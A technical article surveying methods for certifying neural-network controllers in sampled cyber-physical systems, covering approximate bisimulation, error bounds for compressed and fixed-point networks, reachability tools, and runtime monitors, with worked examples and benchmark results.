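The published evidence about such models consists of success rates. 凤凰网 reports that Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. One Google DeepMind model tracked the task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. The company did not disclose the number of trials or how long they lasted. A success rate also does not measure safety, because a robot can drop a bracket harmlessly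 or complete the task after swinging its arm too close to a worker.

Approximate bisimulation may still be useful for part of such a robot. If the large model only sets target positions and a conventional controller moves the joints towards them, an engineer can compare the sampled joint controller with its continuous design. The result would bound how far each joint strays from the continuous design's path for the same targets, but it would not show that the targets are safe.

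## How can a changed, compressed or rounded network be compared with the verified one?

After proving a network's closed loop safe, engineers often retrain the network on new data, compress it to fit a small processor, or round its weights to fewer bits. Repeating the safety proof each time can be slow, so several researchers bound how far the new network's outputs can differ from the old one's. But safety depends on the plant's states, so a second calculation has to turn this output bound into a bound on the states.

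### Merging the two networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, call two feedforward networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs for the same input are always at most ε apart. Despite its name, the relation compares only outputs and not moves between states, because a feedforward network computes its output in a single pass. Their ε is the network error η of the previous section, not a distance between plant states.

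To bound η, they merge the two networks into one:

1. Both networks receive the same input, and their layers run side by side without connections between them.
2. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers that pass values on unchanged make up the difference.
3. A final layer subtracts one output from the other.

The merged network's output is exactly the difference between the outputs of the two original networks. A reachability tool then computes a set that contains every output for a given set of inputs, and the largest value in that set bounds η.

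Suppose that rounding turns the two-node network from the running example, −3 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x), into −3.05 · ReLU(x) + 2.98 · ReLU(−x). The merged network computes the difference, 0.05 · ReLU(x) + 0.02 · ReLU(−x), which is at most 0.055 for |x| ≤ 1.1. Comparing separately computed output ranges would give a bound of about 6.7, because the two outputs could then come from different values of x.

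Xiang and Shao first compressed a random network with five hidden layers of 50 nodes into one with two hidden layers of 10, and obtained a bound of 26.12. The bound is hard to judge because a random network has no task, and so no safety margin to compare it with.

In their second, more informative test, they compressed 27 of the ACAS Xu networks from six hidden layers of 50 nodes to two layers of 10, and checked one safety property of the outputs. To allow for the compression, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by η. This check proved 18 of the originals safe. The other nine results were inconclusive, although six of those originals are safe. The 18 were exactly the safe originals whose compressed versions were accurate enough to keep η below 0.03.

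Checking all 27 original networks took about 2,240 s, while checking the small ones took 13 s. But an engineer still has to check the originals in the nine inconclusive cases, which include most of the slow ones and take about 1,790 s, so the total time saved is only about a fifth. The reported times also seem to leave out the calculation of η, which requires the tool to analyse the original network as part of the merged one.

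### Why equal inputs are not enough in a loop

If two closed loops start from the same state, their networks receive the same input only at the first update. The first outputs may differ by up to η, which moves the plants to different states, so the networks receive different inputs at the second update. If these states are 0.01 apart and the old network has slope −3, the second outputs may differ by up to 0.03 + η.

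Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore use a condition that allows for different inputs. Two networks N₁ and N₂ conform with constants L and η if

|N₁(x₁) − N₂(x₂)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂| + η

for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ in the region. Their paper writes ε for η. For vectors, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. When the inputs are equal, the condition limits the output difference to η, as before. Conversely, if the networks differ by at most η on equal inputs and one of them has Lipschitz constant L, the condition holds with these two numbers.

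L can also be smaller than either network's Lipschitz constant, but then η has to be larger. For example, if we compare u = −3x with itself on |x| ≤ 1 and set L to 1, the inputs −1 and 1 are 2 apart and their outputs are 6 apart, so η has to be at least 4 even though the networks are identical. A large η therefore doesn't always mean that the two networks disagree.

To check the condition, Habeeb and colleagues also merge the networks, but give each its own input, which doubles the number of input variables. Extra nodes compute the input distance δ and output distance γ, using the identity |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). An existing verification tool, nnenum, then searches for inputs with γ ≥ Lδ + η. If there are none, the networks conform.

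### How the bound grows with each step

Habeeb and colleagues assume a linear plant in discrete time, x(next) = Ax + Bu. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a distance, and ‖B‖ does the same for the effect of the control. If the two loops are a distance Δ apart, their outputs differ by at most LΔ + η, so one step later they are at most

‖A‖ · Δ + ‖B‖ · (LΔ + η) = gΔ + ‖B‖η

apart, where g = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L. Two runs from the same state start with Δ = 0. After one step the bound is ‖B‖η, after two steps it is ‖B‖η(1 + g), and after k steps it is

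‖B‖η · (1 + g + … + g^(k−1)) = ‖B‖η · (1 − g^k)/(1 − g).

The bound never exceeds ‖B‖η/(1 − g) if g is below 1, grows by ‖B‖η per step if g is 1, and grows exponentially if g is above 1.

They tested this on a simulated rocket landing, where the state consists of height and speed and the network sets the thrust. They trained five networks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, with up to six hidden layers of as many as 500 nodes. They also used a second plant in which both height and speed shrink by 20% per step without any thrust. No real rocket behaves like this, but it makes g smaller than 1. With L = 1 and η = 2, the bounds are as follows:

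| Plant | ‖A‖ | ‖B‖ | g | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 1.001 | 0.1 | 1.101 | 3.20 | about 30,000 |
| Modified plant | 0.801 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

For the modified plant, 2.02 is also the limit for all time. A bound of 30,000 is useless because the rocket starts at a height of 60 and a speed of 40. The sampling period is 0.001, presumably in seconds, so the bound reaches 30,000 after a tenth of a second.

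In the simulations, pairs of networks always deviated less than the bound, and the gap between the bound and the measured deviation was larger for the rocket than for the modified plant. Habeeb and colleagues describe the actual deviation as considerably smaller than the bound, and note that tighter bounds will be crucial for transferring proofs from one network to another. They found that the smallest possible L gives the tightest bound, since g contains L and the bound contains powers of g. When networks did not conform, the tool usually found a counterexample within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, and the time grew with network size.

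They also checked eight pairs of networks from VCAS, a benchmark in which one aircraft avoids another by climbing or descending. These networks have five hidden layers of 20 nodes, and each check took less than a second. For one pair they tried several values of L and η, but used them in the bounds for the two rocket plants, so the results do not describe how far an aircraft would stray. VCAS networks select one of nine advisories by score, so the old and new networks may select different ones if the top two scores are less than η apart.

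### What adding the norms leaves out

The formula for g adds the controller's effect to the plant's, as if the controller always pushed the two runs apart, but a good controller brings them together. In the running example with a sampling period of 0.1 s, the plant multiplies the gap between the runs by 1.105 per step, and the control law u = −3x reduces the gap by 0.316 times its starting size. The true factor is therefore 1.105 − 0.316, or 0.79, while the formula gives 1.105 + 0.316, or 1.42.

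Suppose the verified network computes −3x exactly and its replacement differs from it by at most 0.05 on equal inputs. The networks then conform with L = 3 and η = 0.05. The bound of Habeeb and colleagues is 0.41 after 1 s and about 530,000 after 5 s. With the true factor, the gap at the sampling instants never exceeds 0.025.

Since g is at least ‖A‖, the bound can stay finite only if the plant contracts by itself while its input is held constant. This requirement excludes every plant that needs feedback to be stable, however similar the two networks are. An unstable plant does not contract under any choice of distance.

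The calculation that bounds rounding errors in an incrementally stable system works better here. Replacing the network adds at most ‖B‖η to the gap at each step, so if the verified loop multiplies any existing gap by at most q < 1, the gap never exceeds ‖B‖η/(1 − q). This requires only a proof that the verified loop contracts and the network error on equal inputs, which the merged network of Xiang and Shao provides.

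### Does approximate bisimulation ask too much of two networks?

Habeeb and colleagues argue that approximate bisimulation is too strong a requirement here because, in their reading, it would force the networks' outputs to be within ε of each other whenever their inputs are. They therefore accept that the gap between two loops grows with every step.

But approximate bisimulation of the closed loops limits the distance between their states, not between the networks' outputs. In the example above, all pairs of states at most 0.025 apart form an approximate bisimulation. The networks' outputs for such a pair may differ by 3 · 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.125, five times the tolerance. The next states are still at most 0.79 · 0.025 + 0.0053 = 0.025 apart, because the output difference affects the plant for only 0.1 s and most of it pushes the states together.

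The objection does hold for loops that don't contract. If the verified network is the sawtooth from the previous section, its loop has many resting points, and a small change may send a run to a different one. Comparing both networks with a third controller can sometimes help. If the old and new networks both stay within 0.05 of the law u = −3x, each loop stays within 0.025 of the law's loop, so the two loops are at most 0.05 apart. Habeeb and colleagues did not test whether the rocket networks' loops contract, and nothing here shows that they do.

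These results compare states only at the sampling instants, so a proof about a continuous plant must also allow for the plant's motion between samples, as Liu does.

### Comparing a continuous network with a discrete one

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, has the form x' = f(x), where a network computes f. It takes the state at time 0 as input and outputs the state at time 1. A residual network, or ResNet, with one block maps an input u to u + f(u), which is one Euler step of length 1 for the same equation. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between the two so that a safety proof for one carries over to the other.

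Taylor's theorem gives the error of this Euler step as

½ · f'(x) · f(x),

evaluated at some unknown point x on the path between time 0 and time 1. For f(x) = −2x and an input of 1, the neural ODE gives 0.135 and the ResNet gives −1, so the error is 1.135. The formula becomes 2x, and since x lies between 0.135 and 1 on this path, the error must be between 0.27 and 2. With several variables, each component of the error may have its own point x. Sayed and colleagues state the theorem with a single point, but the box they use in their example covers every combination.

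To bound the error for a whole set of inputs, the method computes all the states the neural ODE can pass through and evaluates the formula on this set. It then adds the resulting error set to the ResNet's output set. If the sum lies inside the safe set, the neural ODE is safe. The method also works in the opposite direction, from the neural ODE to the ResNet, with the sign of the error reversed.

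In a five-variable example, no component of the error exceeded 0.064. An earlier bound, which multiplies this number by (e^L − 1)/L, gives 0.64 with L = 3.62. Only the new bound was small enough to prove safety in both directions. The improvement comes from evaluating the error along the actual paths instead of assuming it grows at the Lipschitz rate.

The method saves little work when the aim is to prove the neural ODE safe, because the error calculation already requires the neural ODE's reachable states. It is more useful for certifying the discrete version from an existing analysis of the continuous model. The example uses tanh, a smooth activation function. Sayed and colleagues expect the approach to work for ReLU networks too, but leave them for later. They also compare only one pass through the network. If a program fed the output back as the next input, the errors could build up as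 they do in a control loop.

### Rounding within an error budget

Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits after the point. With four digits after the point, a program can store only multiples of 1/16, so it stores 0.7 as 0.6875. With eight bits in all, including the sign, it can store numbers from −8 to about 7.94. It clamps anything outside this range, which means replacing it with the nearest limit. Using more digits after the point makes the rounding error smaller, but clamping can cause a large error, such as when a command of −10 becomes −8.

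*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between an original ReLU network and its fixed-point version. The method encloses the possible values in zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides that track how values depend on each other. Its main improvement is treating rounding and clamping as one operation, which adds one source of uncertainty per node instead of two. On ACAS Xu networks, the more precise version of the method gave error ranges 70 to 85% narrower than those of a leading earlier method for the two smallest input regions tested, but the earlier method was more accurate for larger regions. A simpler version was about 300 times faster than the earlier method on average. A bound on η must cover every state the loop may enter, so an engineer would have to choose between many small regions and a few large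 ones with looser bounds.

One can also fix the error first and generate code to fit it. Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this with a tool called Nexus, which works in two phases:

1. It computes the states that the plant can reach under the sampled network, using real-valued arithmetic. At every update it widens the range of the network's output by a budget η in both directions. If the result contains no unsafe state, every controller within η of the network is safe for the period analysed.
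2. It takes the range of inputs found in the first phase and chooses the number of bits for each value in the network. The choice keeps the total rounding error within η and avoids overflow, while using as few bits as possible.

The second phase takes its input ranges from the first, because generating a fixed-point program requires bounds on how large its numbers can become. In one example, a network with ten hidden nodes balances a pendulum on a cart. Nexus proved that all four state variables stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for 1 s, with a budget of 0.00001, and generated code that takes 14 clock cycles per output.

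Harikishan and colleagues tried twelve benchmarks with two budgets:

| Budget η | Proved safe | Code generated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7 of 12 | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 8 of 12 | 7 |

The extra proof at the smaller budget was for a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Harikishan's thesis, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (2024), explains that the budget applies at every update, so the computed ranges widen until they leave the safe region. The car's run has 95 updates. In a loop with a known contraction rate, the same errors would have a limited effect. In the running example, a budget of 0.001 adds 0.0005 to the tolerance, however long the run.

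Code generation for a cruise controller with five hidden layers failed with an error budget of 0.001 but succeeded with the smaller budget of 0.00001, because the runs with the larger budget started with 20 binary digits after the point and the others with 32. The code generated for the smaller budget also meets the larger one. For a similar controller with seven hidden layers, neither setting worked because the estimated rounding errors grew too much from layer to layer.

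The largest network for which Nexus completed both phases has 1,820 parameters. For two larger benchmarks, with 3,500 and 3,920 parameters, the reachability analysis became too imprecise to give an answer. The tool reported the two largest benchmarks, with 13,540 and 20,800 parameters, as unsafe under the chosen conditions.

### A rule that no rounding error can satisfy

Nexus proves safety only for a limited time. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the idea to unlimited time and show that some correct proofs leave no room for error. In their example, a robot can only move towards an obstacle or stand still. Every T seconds, it may choose any speed v that keeps the remaining distance p at zero or more until the next update, which means p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic, this rule keeps the robot safe forever.

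With finite precision, the actual speed may be slightly higher than the chosen one. At p = 0 the robot has to choose v = 0, and any positive error then pushes it into the obstacle. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because a tiny forward error at every update eventually carries the robot across any gap. A robot that can also reverse avoids the collision by choosing v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest error, and backing away when it gets too close. The safe rule therefore needs a way to correct errors, just as a tolerance that holds indefinitely needs contraction.

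Teuber and colleagues test whether a control rule is robust by treating control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent chooses the errors. The rule is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. An existing rule for cruise control with continuous acceleration was not robust, so they modified it. For VCAS, the original rule tolerated limited errors. Once a rule passes, they check that the network follows it despite errors up to δ, then generate fixed-point code whose error stays within that limit.

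### Proofs about real numbers and programs that use floating point

Floating-point rounding is much finer than most fixed-point rounding, but harder to predict. The result depends on the precision and, as in the example from Szász and colleagues, on the order of operations, so two computers can run the same network file and compute slightly different functions. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. A verifier that is sound for the network over the real numbers may be unsound for the program on a particular machine.

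*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the common file formats for exchanging networks hide implementation details such as number types and numerical optimisations. Software verification tools could check the network's code directly, but they do not scale well to large networks, so engineers either return to models with infinite precision or give up verification and rely on tests.

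How much this matters depends on the margin in the proof. At a sampling period of 0.01 s, the running example tolerates a network error of up to 0.077, far more than ordinary floating-point rounding causes as long as the intermediate values stay moderate. A proof without a margin has no such protection, and neither does a network that chooses among commands, because a tiny error can change its choice when two commands are nearly tied.

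*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) avoids the problem for networks with few inputs by rounding the inputs to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so an engineer can run the deployed program on every one. The results are exact for that program, including its rounding errors.

This also makes it easier to compare a network with a smooth law. In the running example, a grid with a spacing of 0.001 has 2,201 points for |x| ≤ 1.1. Rounding moves the input by at most 0.0005, which changes the output of u = −3x by at most 0.0015. The error η is therefore at most the largest difference between the network and the law at any grid point, plus 0.0015. The network's slope doesn't matter, because the program evaluates the network only at grid points. However, an ACAS Xu network has five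 inputs, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10 billion points.

### What aviation guidance asks for

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on the target hardware. Developers have to identify every conversion or optimisation between the two and verify that none has adversely altered the model's required properties. They also have to assess how differences between the training and target platforms could affect the model's behaviour, and test the inference model's performance. A proved bound on η could help show that a conversion did no harm, but for a controller, developers would also have to calculate how that error affects the closed loop.

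## Can the sampled system be certified directly instead?

Approximate bisimulation starts from a proof about a continuous closed loop. The main alternative is to compute the reachable set of the implemented system directly, with a continuous plant and a sampled network. This requires neither a contraction rate nor an earlier proof, and it works for controllers that jump between commands. However, the computed set is always somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with every update.

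### One cycle of the calculation

Clavière and colleagues developed such a method for ACAS Xu in 2020. They represent the possible states as boxes, each giving a range for every state variable, and pair each box with the command currently in force. One cycle of the calculation covers one sampling period:

1. A validated simulation solves the plant's equation for all states in the box at once, with a guaranteed bound on the numerical error. It gives a box containing every state the plant passes through during the period, and a smaller box for the end of the period.
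2. If the first of these boxes contains no unsafe state, the plant is safe for that period.
3. A network verifier takes the box at the start of the period, when the program reads the state, and computes a range for each of the network's scores. Every command whose score could be the best is possible.
4. Each possible command, paired with the box at the end of the period, starts the next cycle.

The proof covers the motion between samples because the first step encloses the whole period. With five possible commands, the number of boxes could grow fivefold in each cycle and reach 95 trillion after 20 cycles. Clavière and colleagues therefore merge the closest boxes that share a command until at most five remain. The merged boxes still contain every reachable state, but they also contain some states that the aircraft can't reach.

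They divided the possible first sightings of the other aircraft into 198,764 boxes, by position and heading, and followed each for up to 20 s. When a proof failed, they split the box into eight and tried again, at most twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the left or right. For simplicity, they assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and that the other aircraft flies straight.

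In the running example with h = 0.1 s, checking one sampling period is enough for a proof that holds for all time. If all of |x| ≤ 1 is treated as a single box, the network's output lies between −3 and 3, and the calculation has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 3. The state could then reach 1.42, so the check fails. It succeeds when the range is split into four boxes of width 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, u lies between −3 and −1.5, so the state never rises above 1 during the hold. States that start in the other boxes also stay within |x| ≤ 1, so the same argument applies to every later period.

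With twenty boxes, the method proves the loop safe at h = 0.5 s. The hold-error tolerance D/λ stays within the safety margin only for h up to about 0.017 s, and even the exactly calculated gap between the two loops does so only up to about 0.15 s. The box method also works for the sawtooth network, whose loop does not contract. The sawtooth widens each output range by at most 0.05 at either end, and four boxes are still enough at h = 0.1 s. Its steep slopes don't affect the proof as long as the verifier finds these ranges.

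### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition for tools that verify neural control loops. Three of the four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, model the sampled controller. The table shows their results on seven of the twelve benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Sampling period | Horizon | Updates | Result |
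|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | all three tools, 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 | all three tools, 3.2 to 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 | all three tools, 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | two tools, 33 s and 58 min |
| Double pendulum (one of two controllers) | 4 | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | two tools, 67 s and 14 min |
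| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 | one tool, for fewer starting states, 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | 40 | one tool, for fewer starting states, 7 s |

The tools can also find failures, and all three took 2 to 7 s to find a run that leaves the safe region on an airplane model with 12 state variables. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

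The number of state variables alone doesn't explain which problems are hard. Two tools handled a quadrotor with 12 variables over 50 updates, but none handled the full cart problem, which has four variables and 500 updates. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large. A drone controller running at 500 Hz makes as many updates in one second as the cart's controller does in ten. The cart problem is also demanding because the position and angle must end up within 0.001 of their targets. For the docking problem, Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety condition.

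The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts at every instant, and this changes the result for a single pendulum. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s until 1 s. The other three tools proved that the controller meets this requirement when it updates every 0.05 s. With continuous feedback, a run from one corner of the starting set misses the 0.5 s deadline, so an engineer who required a continuous proof first would have rejected a sampled controller that meets the requirement.

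### Why faster updates make the proof harder

A direct proof adds error at every update, for example by replacing a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it. If this error doesn't depend on the sampling period h, faster sampling increases the total. The hold error shrinks with faster sampling, because the state has less time to move between updates.

The running example shows both effects. Suppose the direct analysis widens the set by 0.01 at each update. Contraction limits the total widening, but it shrinks the set less over a short period than over a long one. The table compares the total widening with the tolerance D/λ for holding the output.

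| Sampling period h | Total rounding in the direct proof | Hold-error tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.048 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 s | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 s | 5.0 | 0.006 |

The safety margin is 0.1, so only the direct proof succeeds at a sampling period of 0.1 s, and only the hold-error bound succeeds at the two shorter periods. A more precise analysis would move the crossover, since not every tool adds a fixed error per update. But at high sampling rates, a proof for the continuous model plus a bound on the hold error has a clear advantage.

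ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, observed the loss of precision in a study of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The network normally works from camera images, but in the proof a generative network replaces them. The researchers divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 ranges each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed which cells the aircraft could reach by the next update, and traced these transitions backwards from the edge of the runway. Because there are finitely many cells, this covers runs of any length.

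| Controller frequency | Share of cells proved to keep the aircraft on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with error bounds 10% wider | 83% |

Faster updates usually improve control, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that accumulate in the analysis. This may happen because the aircraft turns through much less than a cell's width in one update. The analysis covers starts up to 10 m from the centre line and headings up to 10° to either side, so a cell is at least 0.16 m by 0.16°. An aircraft 5 m from the line and almost parallel to it turns back at about 3.7° per second, or 0.04° in 0.01 s. From some headings in the cell, it is therefore still within the cell's heading range after the update. The analysis keeps only the cell, not the exact state, so it has to allow for an aircraft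 that never leaves this range.

The same rounding affects the position. Any outward drift takes some states across the edge of their cell, and the analysis must then allow for every position in the next cell, including its far edge. Repeating this at every update produces a run that leaves the runway without turning back, although no real aircraft under this control law would follow it. With one update per second, the aircraft turns through more than 20 cells between updates, so the rounding matters much less.

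### What the continuous result depends on

For the continuous controller, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network with a linear function plus an error band in each cell. The closed loop then becomes a differential equation with a bounded disturbance, which CORA can analyse over a time step of any length, so the number of roundings no longer depends on the controller's frequency.

The aircraft may leave its cell during such a step, so the linear function has to be accurate over a larger region. They estimated this region from random simulations and enlarged it, then checked that the computed path stayed inside. If it didn't, they enlarged the region again. The error band came from the largest differences between the network and the linear function.

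A proof also requires showing that the band covers every state in the region. Two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could neither prove nor refute this for about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues think this is because each condition involves the network's inputs as well as its outputs. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had counterexamples that exceeded the band by about 5%. The team then widened all the bands by 10%, which reduced the verified share from 84% to 83%. The wider bands cover the counterexamples they found, but the result for the whole state space still depends on unproved bounds.

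Even with every band proved, the result would apply only to a controller that acts continuously. An engineer could extend it to a 100 Hz program by adding the hold error to each band and repeating the analysis, which needs no contraction rate. For an aircraft 5 m from the line and heading 10° outwards, the ideal steering angle changes by about 0.03° in 0.01 s and by about 3° in one second. The bands would therefore widen slightly at 100 Hz and substantially at 1 Hz. The network may be steeper than the ideal law, so the engineer would also need a bound on the network's slope. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues did not take this step, and they leave controllers with a varying frequency to future work.

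### Sampling at irregular times

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves stability for networks that receive the state at irregular times. In the first scheme, the program checks the state every few time steps and sends it to the network only if it has changed enough since the last transmission. In the second, the program calculates in advance when to send the next state.

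The proof uses a Lyapunov function that must decrease from one check to the next but may rise in between. To find one, Ma and colleagues bound each neuron's output between two straight lines over a limited range of inputs, and do the same for the nonlinear part of the plant. The search then becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The solution also gives an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system converges to its target.

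The schemes were tested on a simulated pendulum with time steps of 0.01 s and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With a check at every step, the first scheme sent 739 states in 800 steps. With a check every four steps, it sent 179, but the ellipsoid was smaller. The second scheme sent about 220 states, with at most ten steps between transmissions.

The result holds for an unlimited time, but only if the sampling times follow the chosen rule. Unlike the hold-error bound, which covers any delay up to a known limit, it does not cover arbitrary delays from a busy processor. To use the result for safety, an engineer would have to show that the ellipsoid contains no unsafe states. Because the plant model is discrete-time, the engineer would also have to allow for the plant's motion between checks.

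### Proving a rule and enforcing it while the system runs

Another approach is to prove that a rule for choosing commands keeps the system safe, and then make the controller obey that rule. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving properties of systems that combine programs with differential equations, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. In a typical model, the controller may choose any command that satisfies the rule, and the plant then moves for at most T seconds before the next choice. The reaction time T is part of the model, so the proof covers sampling directly, and induction can extend it to any number of cycles.

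*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a rule like the one for Teuber and colleagues' robot: the controller may set any velocity v for which the position after T seconds, p + T·v, is still positive. In the running example, a suitable rule is

|e^T · x + (e^T − 1) · u| ≤ 1.

The expression inside the bars is the state after T seconds. Under a constant command the state moves in only one direction, so it can't leave |x| ≤ 1 and return before T. The rule therefore also covers updates that come sooner than T.

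The ModelPlex technique turns a proved rule into a runtime monitor, a condition that a program can check before applying each command. The monitor needs only the state and the command, so the network can be a black box of any size. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs down to machine code, using three theorem provers, and tests the result on commodity robots. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the generated code checks and corrects the commands of an unverified controller. The code also reports when the plant deviates from its model in a way that may be unsafe. In the running example, the correction could be u = −x, computed from the latest sample. This command holds the state still and always satisfies the rule.

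This keeps the system safe but does not keep its behaviour close to the specification. With T = 0.1 s and x = 1, the rule allows every command from −20 to −1. A network that chooses −20 sends the state almost to −1 in one sampling period, while the continuous loop moves it to 0.82 in the same time. A network that always chooses −1 at this state never moves it.

A monitor also depends on accurate measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives monitors that allow for bounded sensor errors and actuator disturbances. In the running example, a reading of 0.9 normally permits commands up to 0.05. If the reading may be off by 0.01, the true state could be 0.91, and the limit falls to −0.05.

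For Bohrer and colleagues, the remaining question is whether the model is faithful to the physical environment. Once the plant departs from the model, the original theorem no longer guarantees that the fallback command is safe. A fallback may also be hard to find, since an aircraft in flight can't stop as a ground robot often can. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) uses VeriPhy to build such a system for ground robots. It contrasts this with an earlier car controller that computes reachable sets while driving, using a program the engineer has to trust without a proof.

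The monitor's code also has to be correct, and exact bisimulation is a practical way to check it. Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles such as drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which proves that a monitor and its compiled C program have corresponding states at each program point and give equivalent outputs. Both are discrete programs that receive the same inputs, so the comparison needs no tolerance for the plant's motion.

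Engineers can also check before deployment that the network always obeys the rule, as Teuber and colleagues did for VCAS. This removes the need to override its commands, but every new version of the network needs another check. Clavière and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state for which their proof failed.

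### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they assume, how long their guarantees last and how much work a new network causes.

| Method | Main assumptions | Time covered | Work after a network update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate bisimulation with the network in the specification | a safety proof with enough margin, bounds on speed and steepness | unlimited if the loop contracts, otherwise usually short | repeat the proof and the comparison |
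| Approximate bisimulation with a simpler law in the specification | the same for the law, plus a bound on the network error η | unlimited if the law's loop contracts | find a new bound on η |
| Reachable set of the sampled system | a plant model and tight bounds on the network's output | usually seconds, unlimited if the set returns to itself | repeat the calculation |
| Continuous cell analysis plus the hold error | proved error bands in every cell and a bound on the network's slope | unlimited | refit and prove the bands again, then repeat the analysis |
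| Stability under irregular sampling | a discrete, nearly linear plant model and a fixed triggering rule | unlimited within the ellipsoid | solve the optimisation problem again |
| Proved rule with a runtime monitor | an accurate plant model, bounded sensor errors and a safe fallback | unlimited while the assumptions hold | none for safety, but test how often the monitor intervenes |

The last column matters most for networks that change often. A team that retrains every week couldn't repeat a 12-day calculation like the one for ACAS Xu after each retraining. It could keep the same monitor, or check each new network against a fixed limit on η if the network is small enough for a verifier to bound the error.

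## Can a network be trained, or a relation learned, so that the check passes?

The checks described so far start from a finished network. An engineer can instead set a limit on the network error η before training, design the original controller to withstand errors up to that limit, and train the network to stay within it. Researchers have also trained networks to represent the relation between two systems. Neither approach covers the difference between the plant model and the physical plant, which engineers have to measure.

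### A controller that leaves room for the network

Robust model predictive control allows for disturbances by planning within tighter limits than the real ones. Alsmeier and colleagues (2026) use this margin to allow for the error of a network that imitates the controller.

Suppose a unit change in the command changes the next state by at most b, and a gap between two states grows by a factor of at most a per step. A network error of η then moves the state n steps ahead by at most

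b · η · (1 + a + … + a^(n−1)).

The controller keeps the planned state at least this far inside the limits. If a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, as do the earlier bounds that use only a Lipschitz constant. But it has to cover only the planning horizon, because the controller reads the state and replans at every update.

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose four state variables are all concentrations. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed to between 1 and 1.5 mol/L. Each concentration in the reactor must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. The allowed network error is 0.05 mol/L, or 10% of the command range, and the controller also withstands a disturbance of up to 0.001 per step.

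With a = 1.11 and b = 0.05, the limits nine steps ahead move inwards by about 0.05 mol/L at each end, which removes a quarter of the allowed range. The range of planned commands also shrinks by 0.05 at each end, or a fifth in total. The guarantee therefore makes the controller more cautious. In a second example, where the controller plans 30 steps ahead for a drone moving vertically, the tightening removes 31% of the height range and 37% of the speed range.

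### Bounding the error between training points

The earlier formula for the network error also shows how dense the training data must be. An engineer fixes η and the largest error at a training point, η_D, and solves for r, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest training point:

r = (η − η_D) / (L_law + L_net).

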